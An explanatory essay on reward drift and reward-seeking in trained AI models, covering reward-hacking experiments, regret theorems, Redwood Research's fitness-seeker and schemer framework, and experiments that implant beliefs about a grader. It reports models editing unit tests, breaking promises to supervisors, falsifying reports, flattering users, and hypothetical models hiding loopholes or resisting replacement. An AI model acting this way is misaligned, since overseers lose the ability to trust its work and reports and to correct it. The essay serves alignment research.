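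In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) change the reward many times within a single run. Every five steps, a second language model checks 32 recent responses and their scores for suspicious patterns that the reward model favours, and writes at most one new penalty. A judge model then checks every response and subtracts 0.5 for each active penalty that applies. A penalty is dropped when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

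The researchers trained a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on counselling conversations and on short stories. They used outside benchmarks to measure quality:

| Task and benchmark | Training reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, MindEval | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, EQ-Bench | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
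| Stories, EQ-Bench | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. By the end, about 60 per cent of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Other patterns spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of this reasoning that named the forum that the writing prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

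Baldo and colleagues also tried the usual remedy of retraining the reward model, adding about 15,000 comparisons that targeted the exploits to the original 30,000 or so. The new reward model was hardly more accurate on test comparisons (78.61 per cent, up from 78.48), and a policy trained on it again improved and then got worse. Most of this policy's exploits were new, so many exploits seem specific to one reward model. Starting afresh would remove the old exploits, while a penalty for departing from the previous policy would partly preserve them alongside the new ones.

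### Behaviour that outlasts a reward in deployed models

Developers rarely publish enough about their training to show which reward produced a habit, but OpenAI has described two cases. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT‑4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

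Adding a reward signal can reverse a preference even if the original signal stays the same. If the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.4 below a plain one, and user ratings score it 0.6 higher, the total favours flattery by 0.2. OpenAI first changed the model's instructions, then took about 24 hours to return users to the previous version. The rollback removed the new behaviour without further training, so the case does not show whether a corrected reward would have trained it away.

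According to the same account, OpenAI builds these updates by fine-tuning a pretrained base model on responses written by people or existing models, then applying reinforcement learning. This resembles the restart that Wolf and colleagues found most robust. But if an existing model wrote some of the responses, they can carry the effects of earlier rewards into the new starting policy. In the derivation, π₀ then depends on those earlier rewards, and no choice of penalty removes their influence.

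OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread partly through carryover between training rounds. After the launch of GPT‑5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score responses higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins.

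During training, mentions of these creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to responses with those instructions. OpenAI then found many examples containing the words in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT‑5.5. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a phrase more common, the model's responses become fine-tuning data, and the next model produces the phrase more readily.

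OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT‑5.5 never offered that personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT‑5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so part of that training may have used the faulty reward or unfiltered data. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding tool, so it is unclear how much of the habit a corrected reward would have removed.

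## What convergence and regret theorems say about an agent's goals

ChatGPT's talk of goblins outlasted the personality whose reward encouraged it, so the reward in force is an uncertain guide to what a system will do later. People still often reason from a system's reward to its goal, and the theorems on convergence and regret seem to support them. The argument has four steps:

1. The learning algorithm provably approaches optimal behaviour for the reward.
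2. The trained system therefore behaves as a maximiser of that reward.
3. It therefore aims at that reward.
4. It will keep this aim in new situations.

Here, an agent aims at something if it chooses actions because of their expected effect on that thing. An agent is reward-seeking if it chooses actions because of what it believes the scoring process will reward. A policy that always pulls the left lever out of habit can get as much reward as a reward-seeking policy, but it would keep pulling left despite clear evidence that the lever no longer produced reward.

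### Whether training reaches the optimum

Even with a fixed reward, Q-learning's convergence theorem requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, and few practical systems come close to that. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies, too many for training to try each even once. Some actions, such as driving a robot off a roof, also prevent the learner from trying any others.

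If the two-lever task had a third lever that always gave a reward of 1, a learner that never pulled it could still settle on the better of the other two. Its behaviour would then be optimal only among the levers it had tried, which is a weaker result than the theorem guarantees.

When the reward drifts, a learner may have no single policy to converge to, even if it averages everything it has seen. Suppose the first regime of the two-lever task lasts 100 rounds and each later regime lasts twice as long as the one before. The lever with the higher total payoff then changes during each later regime, so the sample-average learner never stops reversing its preference.

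### The learner and the policy it leaves behind

A regret bound covers a whole training run, but developers deploy a single policy from it. If the reward is fixed and the learner's total regret over T rounds is G, the shortfalls of the policies it used add up to G, so a policy picked at random from the run falls short of the best policy by G/T per round on average. A regret of 1,000 over 1,000,000 rounds gives an average shortfall of 0.001 per round. The last policy, which developers usually deploy, can be worse than this average.

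The same calculation supports a much weaker conclusion when the reward drifts. The constant-step learner with α = 0.1 has a dynamic regret of about 5 over the 1,000 rounds of the two-lever task, so a policy from a random round is on average about 0.005 short of the best policy for that round. But if a developer freezes that policy and runs it in regime B, it loses about 0.36 a round on average, because six times out of ten it comes from regime A and pulls left. The learner tracks the reward by updating the policy, so a frozen policy can't track it unless training has also taught the policy to adjust to the payoffs it receives.

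Drift also makes it unclear which reward the frozen policy should maximise. It could be the latest reward or the average, and the best policy for the average, like the safe lever, may not be the best for any reward actually used.

### Many aims behind one behaviour

A policy's total reward depends only on its actions, so a regret theorem cannot distinguish two policies that take the same actions in the same situations for different reasons, even when both are optimal. In the version of the two-lever task with a lamp over the better lever, an agent that goes to the lamp and an agent that knows the payoff rates and aims at payoffs both earn 800.

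Selecting for high reward also does not distinguish between the aims an agent might have. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its environment, training selects equally for reaching the goal, reaching red things, and obtaining reward. An agent could also seek reward as a means to something else. For example, a system with an unrelated aim might score well so that its developers would have no reason to retrain it.

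Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, distinguish three inferences that connect a policy, a goal and a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. Inferring an agent's aim from optimal behaviour is a case of inverse reinforcement learning, where many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. For instance, always pulling left is optimal for every reward function that gives at least as much for left as for right, including one that gives nothing for either.

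Drift can narrow down what an agent is aiming at by ruling out aims that stayed still while the reward moved. If a frozen agent stays on the better lever through many swaps, it can't merely prefer the left lever. Whatever it aims at must move when the better lever does. The payoff and the lamp both do, so the agent could be aiming at either.

Regret doesn't distinguish between these policies, so which one an agent learns can depend on how training searches for them. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies singular learning theory, which relates the course of training to the geometry of the function that training minimises. It predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to more complex ones with low regret. A later policy may use a different algorithm rather than refine the earlier one. On this account, training may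 favour a habit that helps in many environments, such as acquiring resources, because it is simpler to represent than a separate policy for each environment. Convergence theorems don't account for this preference for simplicity.

### A mouse that goes to the corner

A goal that fits the training data may be the wrong one in a new situation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses this using the example of a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

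Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of the training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. A training method that only guarantees an expected return within 0.01 of the best could produce this policy. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90 per cent of the mazes after deployment, and each mistake lowers the return by 0.8, the policy loses 0.72 on average.

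The theorem proves that such a policy exists among the near-optimal ones, but not that training will find it. In CoinRun, adding a few levels with randomly placed coins to training made agents much more likely to look for the coin.

They also prove that a different training objective removes the problem. Instead of maximising average return over a fixed set of mazes, training minimises worst-case regret against an adversary that chooses the mazes. Because the policy sees the maze layout, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore in any mixture of mazes it meets after deployment. A policy that always goes to the corner can have high regret, because the adversary can put the cheese elsewhere.

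The guarantee assumes that developers can train in the unusual mazes and that the reward is still correct there. In grid-world experiments, methods based on worst-case regret were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find a policy that met the standard.

The theorem also keeps the intended goal fixed. Suppose instead that the adversary chooses between regimes A and B, and that the agent makes one pull without knowing the regime. Pulling left with probability p has a regret of 0.6(1 − p) in regime A and 0.6p in regime B, so tossing a coin minimizes the worst-case regret, at 0.3. If the steady lever that pays 0.6 in both regimes is available, the agent should pull it, because its regret is only 0.2. An observer might conclude that the agent didn't care which regime applied, when it had no evidence of which one did. For situations that the agent only partly observes,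 Abdel Sadek and colleagues add to their bound the regret that no fixed policy could avoid.

### What low regret does require

Theorems that concern only behaviour also don't rule out reward-directed aims in trained systems. Some theorems do imply something about the agent's internals, because certain behaviour is impossible without certain information.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves results of this kind for agents that bet on uncertain events. The two-lever task gives a simple case. If a history from regime A and a history from regime B leave the agent's memory in the same state, the agent must pull left with the same probability q after both. As a share of the best possible reward, 0.8, its loss is then 0.75(1 − q) in regime A and 0.75q in regime B, which average to 0.375 for any q. If the agent's average loss over pairs with one history from each regime is 0.03,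 at most 8 per cent of those pairs can share a memory state.

If regimes that call for opposite choices can look the same at the moment of choosing, an agent that does well across them must keep track of which regime it is in. Nayebi compares the persistent variables that do this to the states that regulate emotion and bodily needs in animals, a comparison of function and not of feelings. If a lamp showed the current regime, an agent that could see it would not need to remember past payoffs.

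The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns agents that receive a goal as input, such as a maintenance robot told to repair a machine or else alert an engineer. They show how to recover the environment's transition probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals and recording which option it takes. If the agent achieves every goal of up to n steps with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, the error in the recovered value of a transition probability P is at most

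√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.1. If an agent only has to achieve immediate results, its policy provably need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

These theorems count against the idea that a trained policy must be a set of habits with no knowledge of consequences. If the scoring process is part of the environment that the agent has learned to predict, the agent may have all the information it needs to seek reward. But both theorems are about what an agent must know to pursue a given goal well, so they don't establish which goal a system pursues when nobody specifies one.

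Even an agent's knowledge can be hard to infer from its choices, because it only needs to know which payoff rate is higher to pick the better lever. Nayebi shows that one can recover the agent's estimates of these rates by repeatedly offering it a choice between the same bet and a lottery, varying the lottery's chance of winning. With ten lotteries and an average loss of 1 per cent, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 0.0225, a typical error of at most 0.15. With one lottery, the bound allows an error of 0.5, which makes it almost uninformative.

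### The strongest conclusion from each theorem

| Type of result | What it supports about the trained system |
|---|---|
| Convergence with a fixed reward | In the limit, it takes the best actions for that reward, for reasons the theorem leaves open |
| Convergence to a neighbourhood (Csáji and Monostori) | Its value estimates stay near those for a base reward, which may never have applied exactly |
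| Low static regret (Even-Dar and colleagues) | The learner earned nearly as much as the best fixed policy, but the final policy may favour any of the rewards |
| Low dynamic regret (Besbes and colleagues) | The learner followed the reward while its updates were running |
| Optimal behaviour across hidden tasks (Ortega and colleagues) | With frozen weights, it acts as if it inferred the current reward, within the range of its training |
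| Necessary memory and world models (Nayebi; Richens and colleagues) | It has the information about regimes or consequences that its tasks required |
| Low worst-case regret (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | It acts almost as well as a maximiser of the intended reward, throughout the range of situations that the adversary could choose |

The worst-case regret result comes closest to a claim about goals. A policy that satisfies it could still have an aim other than maximizing reward, but in the cases the result covers, that aim could affect the policy's behaviour only where doing so lost almost no reward.

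### The dispute over reward as a target

Since 2022, AI safety researchers have argued about whether trained policies optimise reward. Sceptics started from policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in which reward determines how the policy changes but need not be an input to it. If a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. They strengthen thoughts about reward only if such thoughts contributed to the robot's choices. A robot that had come to care about clean rooms would have a reason to avoid pressing a button that triggers its reward, since the update would make it care about pressing buttons instead.

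The sceptics also reject the appeal to convergence theorems. Value iteration computes an optimal policy by passing the value of each reward back to every state from which the agent can reach it. If taking a drug on another continent had a large enough reward, the optimal policy would be to travel there. A real agent learns from what it has tried, so the theorems don't imply that it will become an addict. The sceptics also argue that selecting for reward isn't enough to make an agent aim at reward, since evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people mostly aim at other things.

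Critics reply that a simple update rule can produce a system that works quite differently from the rule. Their main example is a recurrent network that changes levers after their rewards are swapped, even though its weights are frozen. Policy gradient does no planning, but the network it trained acts like a learning algorithm that maximises reward. This result depends on the rewards drifting during training. Critics also cite evolution, which cannot plan but produced people who plan how to win at Go.

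Another objection is that reward-seeking earns more reward. Suppose that in 5 per cent of tasks a faulty grader rewards a wrong answer instead of the right one. A policy that always gives the right answer earns 0.95 per task, while a perfect reward-seeker earns 1. Training would favour the reward-seeker, provided the policy sometimes tries those wrong answers. If the grader were flawless, the reward-seeker would have no advantage.

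The sceptics accept that an algorithm that explicitly searches for the plan with the highest reward optimises reward, and their main critic accepts that even a planning algorithm can learn a policy that does not. The two sides still disagree about how often training large models produces reward-seeking and how often it produces some other aim that happened to earn reward. The answer depends on the network's memory, the variety of its tasks and what it learned before reinforcement learning began.

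The critics and sceptics also mean different things by "optimising reward". Suppose the two-lever machine pays out coins, shows the payoff on a display, and sends a number to the training algorithm. The three always agree during training, and the recurrent network sees only the display. The critics would say that a frozen network optimises reward when it moves to the better lever. The sceptics use "reward" for the number that drives the updates, and they would say a policy optimises it only if it would choose a higher number over the result the number was supposed to record. If somebody rigged the display after training, the network would follow the display rather than the coins or the training signal.

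A December 2025 restatement of the sceptical position explicitly distinguishes reward optimisation, which means trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, from specification gaming, which means finding an unintended way to meet the stated requirements. A coding model that writes the expected test outputs directly into its program is gaming the specification. Language models often do this, but on this view it is not evidence that they optimise reward.

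The restatement also drops one of the original arguments. In 2022, the sceptics reasoned that a system early in training has no concept of reward, so the updates have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a pretrained language model has learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts. The restatement therefore puts the probability of reward optimisation higher than the 2022 argument did, but still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

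A published experiment would refute this prediction if, in more than 70 per cent of clear choices across varied tasks, a system chose to get a higher reward signal without completing the task rather than complete the task without the signal. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, not from instructions or demonstrations, and the system would have to try to influence the signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function. This last condition makes the prediction narrow, because it excludes a reward-seeking model that chose every answer by guessing what its grader would like but never tampered with the grader. According to the restatement, there is no reliable test for this kind of motivation, because different motives can lead to the same behaviour.

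## Whether "the reward" can be a learned target when it keeps changing

A large language model may train under many graders, and under several versions of each, but people who argue about whether trained models seek reward usually assume there is a single reward. We have to decide what "the reward" refers to before we can ask whether a model aims at it.

### Five candidates

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot in three equal phases. The grader gives full marks to short answers in phase 1, long answers in phase 2 and bulleted answers in phase 3, and no marks to the other two formats. A medium-length answer with one bulleted list gets half marks throughout. All three graders also give extra marks for a confident tone. The model could end training with any of five aims:

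| Aim | Effect of drift on learning it | What the model must observe | Behaviour that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest reward function | Each change trains the previous aim away | The features that function scores, here bullets | It keeps writing bullets after learning that the grader has changed |
| The average of the functions | Possible only if old rewards keep their influence | The same features, but not the phase | It chooses the half-mark format, which no grader ranked first |
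| What the functions share | Easier, because drift removes rival aims | The shared feature, here tone | It stays confident when it knows that the current grader penalises confidence |
| The current grader's output | Easier if the model can tell what the grader scores now, and harder if it can't | Evidence about the current grader | It changes format as soon as its beliefs about the grader change |
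| Its own selection | Little direct effect, because selection continues in every phase | How developers decide which model to keep | It turns down a high score if accepting would lead developers to replace it |

"The current grader's output" is ambiguous. If a bug let the model raise the number that drives its updates while the logged score stayed low, the model would have to choose which one to pursue. The period over which it would seek reward is also unclear. According to *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from Redwood Research, which studies risks from misaligned AI, a model could aim at the reward for the whole episode or at the return on its current action, meaning the discounted rewards that follow it. When a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models, both aims produce the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour if developers also score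 individual actions, because the model can then raise one action's score at the expense of the final result.

A model could also aim at reward for every copy that shares its weights. Suppose developers ask it to report its own cheating and score the report separately. A model that aims only at the report's score has a reason to confess, but one that aims at all its copies' scores has a reason to keep quiet so that developers don't fix the loophole. The reward could even come from someone other than the developer. Redwood Research also considers whether a model might help a hostile country that promised to reward it later.

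### The argument that drift prevents reward-seeking

In phase 1 of the chatbot example, aiming for short answers earns full marks, so policy-gradient updates strengthen that aim. In phase 2 it earns nothing, and updates weaken it. No single reward function applies in every phase, so training never consistently reinforces aiming at any one of them. The confident tone earns extra marks in all three phases and survives. If this argument is right, a long run with many reward functions leaves a model with stable proxies and some habits from the latest phase.

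A changing reward can favor "the reward" as a learned target only if the reward functions conflict. If every version of a grader ranked answers in nearly the same way, a policy that aimed at the first version would earn nearly the maximum reward under the others. The updates must also remove old aims, which they may not do if each training round uses the previous policy as its reference, because the old rewards then add up.

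The argument also holds only if the model has no useful evidence, when it answers, about which reward function applies. With such evidence, it could learn a rule whose requirements change with the grader, even if no single reward function lasted.

### The reply that drift favours it

The reply is that one rule did earn reward in every phase, namely to work out what the grader scores now and produce that. Suppose a model that relies on habit needs 200 answers to relearn its format after each change and earns half marks in the meantime. Another model works out the new grader's preference from evidence within 10 answers, also earning half marks until then. The table shows how much of the available reward each loses:

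| Answers between changes | Lost by habit | Lost by inference |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 50% | 2.5% |

If the reward never changed, the two models would differ only at the start. When it drifts often, they keep differing, so training continues to favor inference.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that developers could redirect a deployed model that already aims at high scores with very little training data, because the model mainly has to update its beliefs about what earns those scores. If the model trusts the developers' descriptions of the reward, they might not need any training data.

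The reply holds only if the reward changes often and the model has evidence about the current reward, such as visible tests, earlier scores or a description in its instructions. A network that learns to adapt with frozen weights has the same requirements. The model also has to try reasoning about the grader at least occasionally, and the gain has to outweigh the drawbacks of the extra reasoning.

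Even if all these conditions hold, other rules can track the changes. If the developer announces each change in the chatbot's instructions, a model that follows instructions does just as well as one that aims at the score. If the changes correct mistakes, the intended behaviour may earn high marks throughout. Suppose five successive graders each misjudge a different 2 per cent of tasks. A model that always does the intended task loses only 2 per cent under each, and a reward-seeker does better only if it can tell which tasks the current grader misjudges. If every grader shared a mistake, like the error shared across rounds of reward-model retraining, a fixed habit of exploiting it would earn reward instead.

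### Which motivations training selects

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025 to predict which motivations training will produce. It treats a trained AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are pieces of computation that influence its actions. A pattern causes actions, the actions earn reward, the reward changes the weights, and the changed weights determine which patterns control the AI in deployment. The behavioral selection model predicts that the patterns whose actions most increase their own future influence are the most likely to end up in control.

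Three kinds of pattern can do equally well by this standard. Fitness-seekers aim for influence in deployment or for something that directly leads to it, such as reward. Schemers aim for a more distant goal, such as long-term power, and seek influence as a means to it. Kludges are sets of narrower drives, such as copying the expected answers into a program and agreeing with the user, that together happen to score well.

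Kludges, fitness-seekers and schemers all behave the same way in training, so we can't use the selection model to predict which will emerge. When the reward function changes, a kludge tuned to the old one no longer fits, and the updates have to retune it. A fitness-seeker or a schemer keeps its aim and only revises its beliefs. This suggests that drift adds pressure towards both of them, and not towards reward-seeking in particular.

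Redwood Research argues that schemers have an extra reasoning step that checks whether seeking reward still serves their long-term goal. Training never uses this step, so it might degrade and leave a fitness-seeker. This argument doesn't favour reward on the episode over other things a fitness-seeker could aim at, such as return on the action or being the system that developers deploy.

To separate these aims, developers could run an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the model control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about reward on the episode should do so, even if it knows that developers will then not deploy it, while a model that aims at deployment should refuse. The test works only if the model believes the offer. If developers train against models that fail, they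 may produce models that distrust the test, or that aim at deployment and are harder to detect.

The essay says fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise, and expects real ones to have mixed motives. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed, so that a well-meaning model can also score close to the maximum. A fitness-seeker's aims may also be unstable. "Reward" has no obvious meaning when nobody is scoring the model, so a reward-seeker might act as if it were still in training, or other motives might take over.

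The selection model explains which patterns would survive if they appeared, but not whether they appear in training. It also leaves out changes that happen when a model reflects on its own goals, or when copies influence one another through shared notes. These changes could matter more than the original selection once models run for long periods with memory.

### A race between two skills

A simple mathematical model shows how reward-seeking could spread from rare beginnings. Each response either reasons about the reward or doesn't, and p is the probability that it does. If responses that reason about the reward score R on average and the others score s, the expected reward is

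pR + (1 − p)s.

As with the two levers, policy gradient raises the logit of p at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(R − s), which is slow when p is small. Meanwhile, the ordinary skill s improves on nearly every response and may reach R before reward-seeking becomes common.

The outcome can change if the model trains in many environments. Suppose reasoning about the reward transfers fully between N environments, while ordinary skill does not transfer. Each environment then adds to the same logit, so p grows N times as fast.

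To get a rough threshold, hold R at 0.9, start s at 0.5 and use the same learning rate η for both logits. While p is small, 1/p falls at a rate of about ηN(R − s). The gap R − s, added up over the time s takes to reach 0.9, comes to about 1.76/η. Reward-seeking therefore takes over if

1.76 N > 1/p₀,

where p₀ is the initial probability. If 1 in 100 responses reasons about the reward at the start, the threshold is about 57 environments. If only 1 in 1,000 does, it is about 570. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments that varied in difficulty and similarity gave the same qualitative result: rarer reward-seeking needed more diverse training before it took over.

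These simulations kept each environment's reward fixed, but the formula also covers a simple case of drift. If a single environment's reward changes repeatedly, each change returns s to 0.5 while R stays at 0.9, and each phase lasts until s catches up with R, then 57 changes have the same effect as 57 environments. But if the model has no evidence about the new reward, its reasoning about reward is no better than habit, so R also falls to 0.5. Since R and s are then equal, p does not change.

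Nobody has checked this model against a real training run, so the thresholds only illustrate the dynamics. The model also assumes the two skills are independent, but a policy that reasons about its grader still needs ordinary skill to write a program that passes the tests.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct way to test for reward-seeking is to change a model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define a model as more reward-seeking the more its actions depend on its beliefs about the grader and what the grader will reward.

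The method fine-tunes a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that present a false claim as fact. The documents describe only what various parties prefer, not how AI models respond. The researchers kept the claim out of the prompt because a model might not believe it there, or might recognise that it was being tested.

Changing one belief isn't enough. If a model learns that its grader prefers one coding style and adopts it, the model may have concluded that users want that style too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature f and another party prefers its opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences swap. The measure is

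gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the other party prefers it.

Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half for the grader and half for another party, which was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The features were harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. A model that ignores both parties has a gap near zero, and a positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other party.

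To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The gaps usually matched the party each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four coding tests. The original model already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its new preference least firmly of the three.

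They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run included no safety training, so these are not the models OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The pattern was weaker on individual tests, and on one that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

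A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model could finish a coding task only with a tool that it had to promise a supervisor never to use. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's, the two preferences swapped. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
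|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at nearly the 87 per cent rate shown in the table, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It broke its promise much less often when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, where the model had to falsify a report to succeed.

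The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack by editing the unit tests that graded their code. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for its reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently judged that the Kimi version learned to reward-hack less strongly. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught something broader than test editing.

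A model aiming at an old reward function, an average or a shared feature would not be expected to produce these results, because its beliefs about the current grader would not matter to that aim. But the experiment can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being retrained. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The difference matters when developers correct a grader, since a model that values approval itself would follow the correction. A similar question about o3 came up in the discussion around *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*. Some people who saw o3's reasoning after capabilities training concluded that it was only seeking reward on the episode, and the reply was "we can't tell what it is". *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list that Apollo published after the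 paper, begins with whether reward-seeking models are harder to align. Its strongest case for worry is models that please their overseers now to achieve something else later.

### How far the evidence reaches

Fine-tuning on documents can change more than the intended belief. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that training on documents that merely discuss reward hacking by Claude, Anthropic's model, can make reward hacking more or less common. Højmark and colleagues avoided describing AI behaviour in their documents, but they did not broadly compare their models on unrelated tasks before and after fine-tuning.

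The late checkpoint also mentioned the invented facts more often in its reasoning, which alone could have widened the gap. The average gap still grew when the researchers kept only responses that recalled the facts correctly. But on ten of the tests, this left at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's responses, so the check relies on small samples.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. When the researchers stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead of implanting it through fine-tuning, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated the conflict as a test in one example and wrote the code in the users' style. The researchers found no clear sign that models doubted the implanted beliefs, but a more capable model might notice that they were implanted and hide its preferences. A gap near zero would then be hard to interpret.

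The results also depend on context. A model might think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation, so the researchers limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, mostly short programming tasks. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run.

The researchers did not vary how often the reward changed, which is the main limitation on what their results show about drift. The late checkpoint differed from the early one in total training, abilities and the range of tasks it had seen. Any of these could have increased reward-seeking even if no grader had changed.

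To test the two drift arguments, a developer could train three copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps. The first copy would keep a single grader. The second would go through ten conflicting graders with no sign of which was in force, and the third would go through the same ten with evidence about the current one in its input. That evidence would have to be something like visible test results rather than instructions, so that a model that only follows instructions could not do equally well. The developer could then measure each copy's gap in the grader's favour. If drift prevents reward-seeking only when the model can't see the changes, the second copy should have a small gap and the third the largest.
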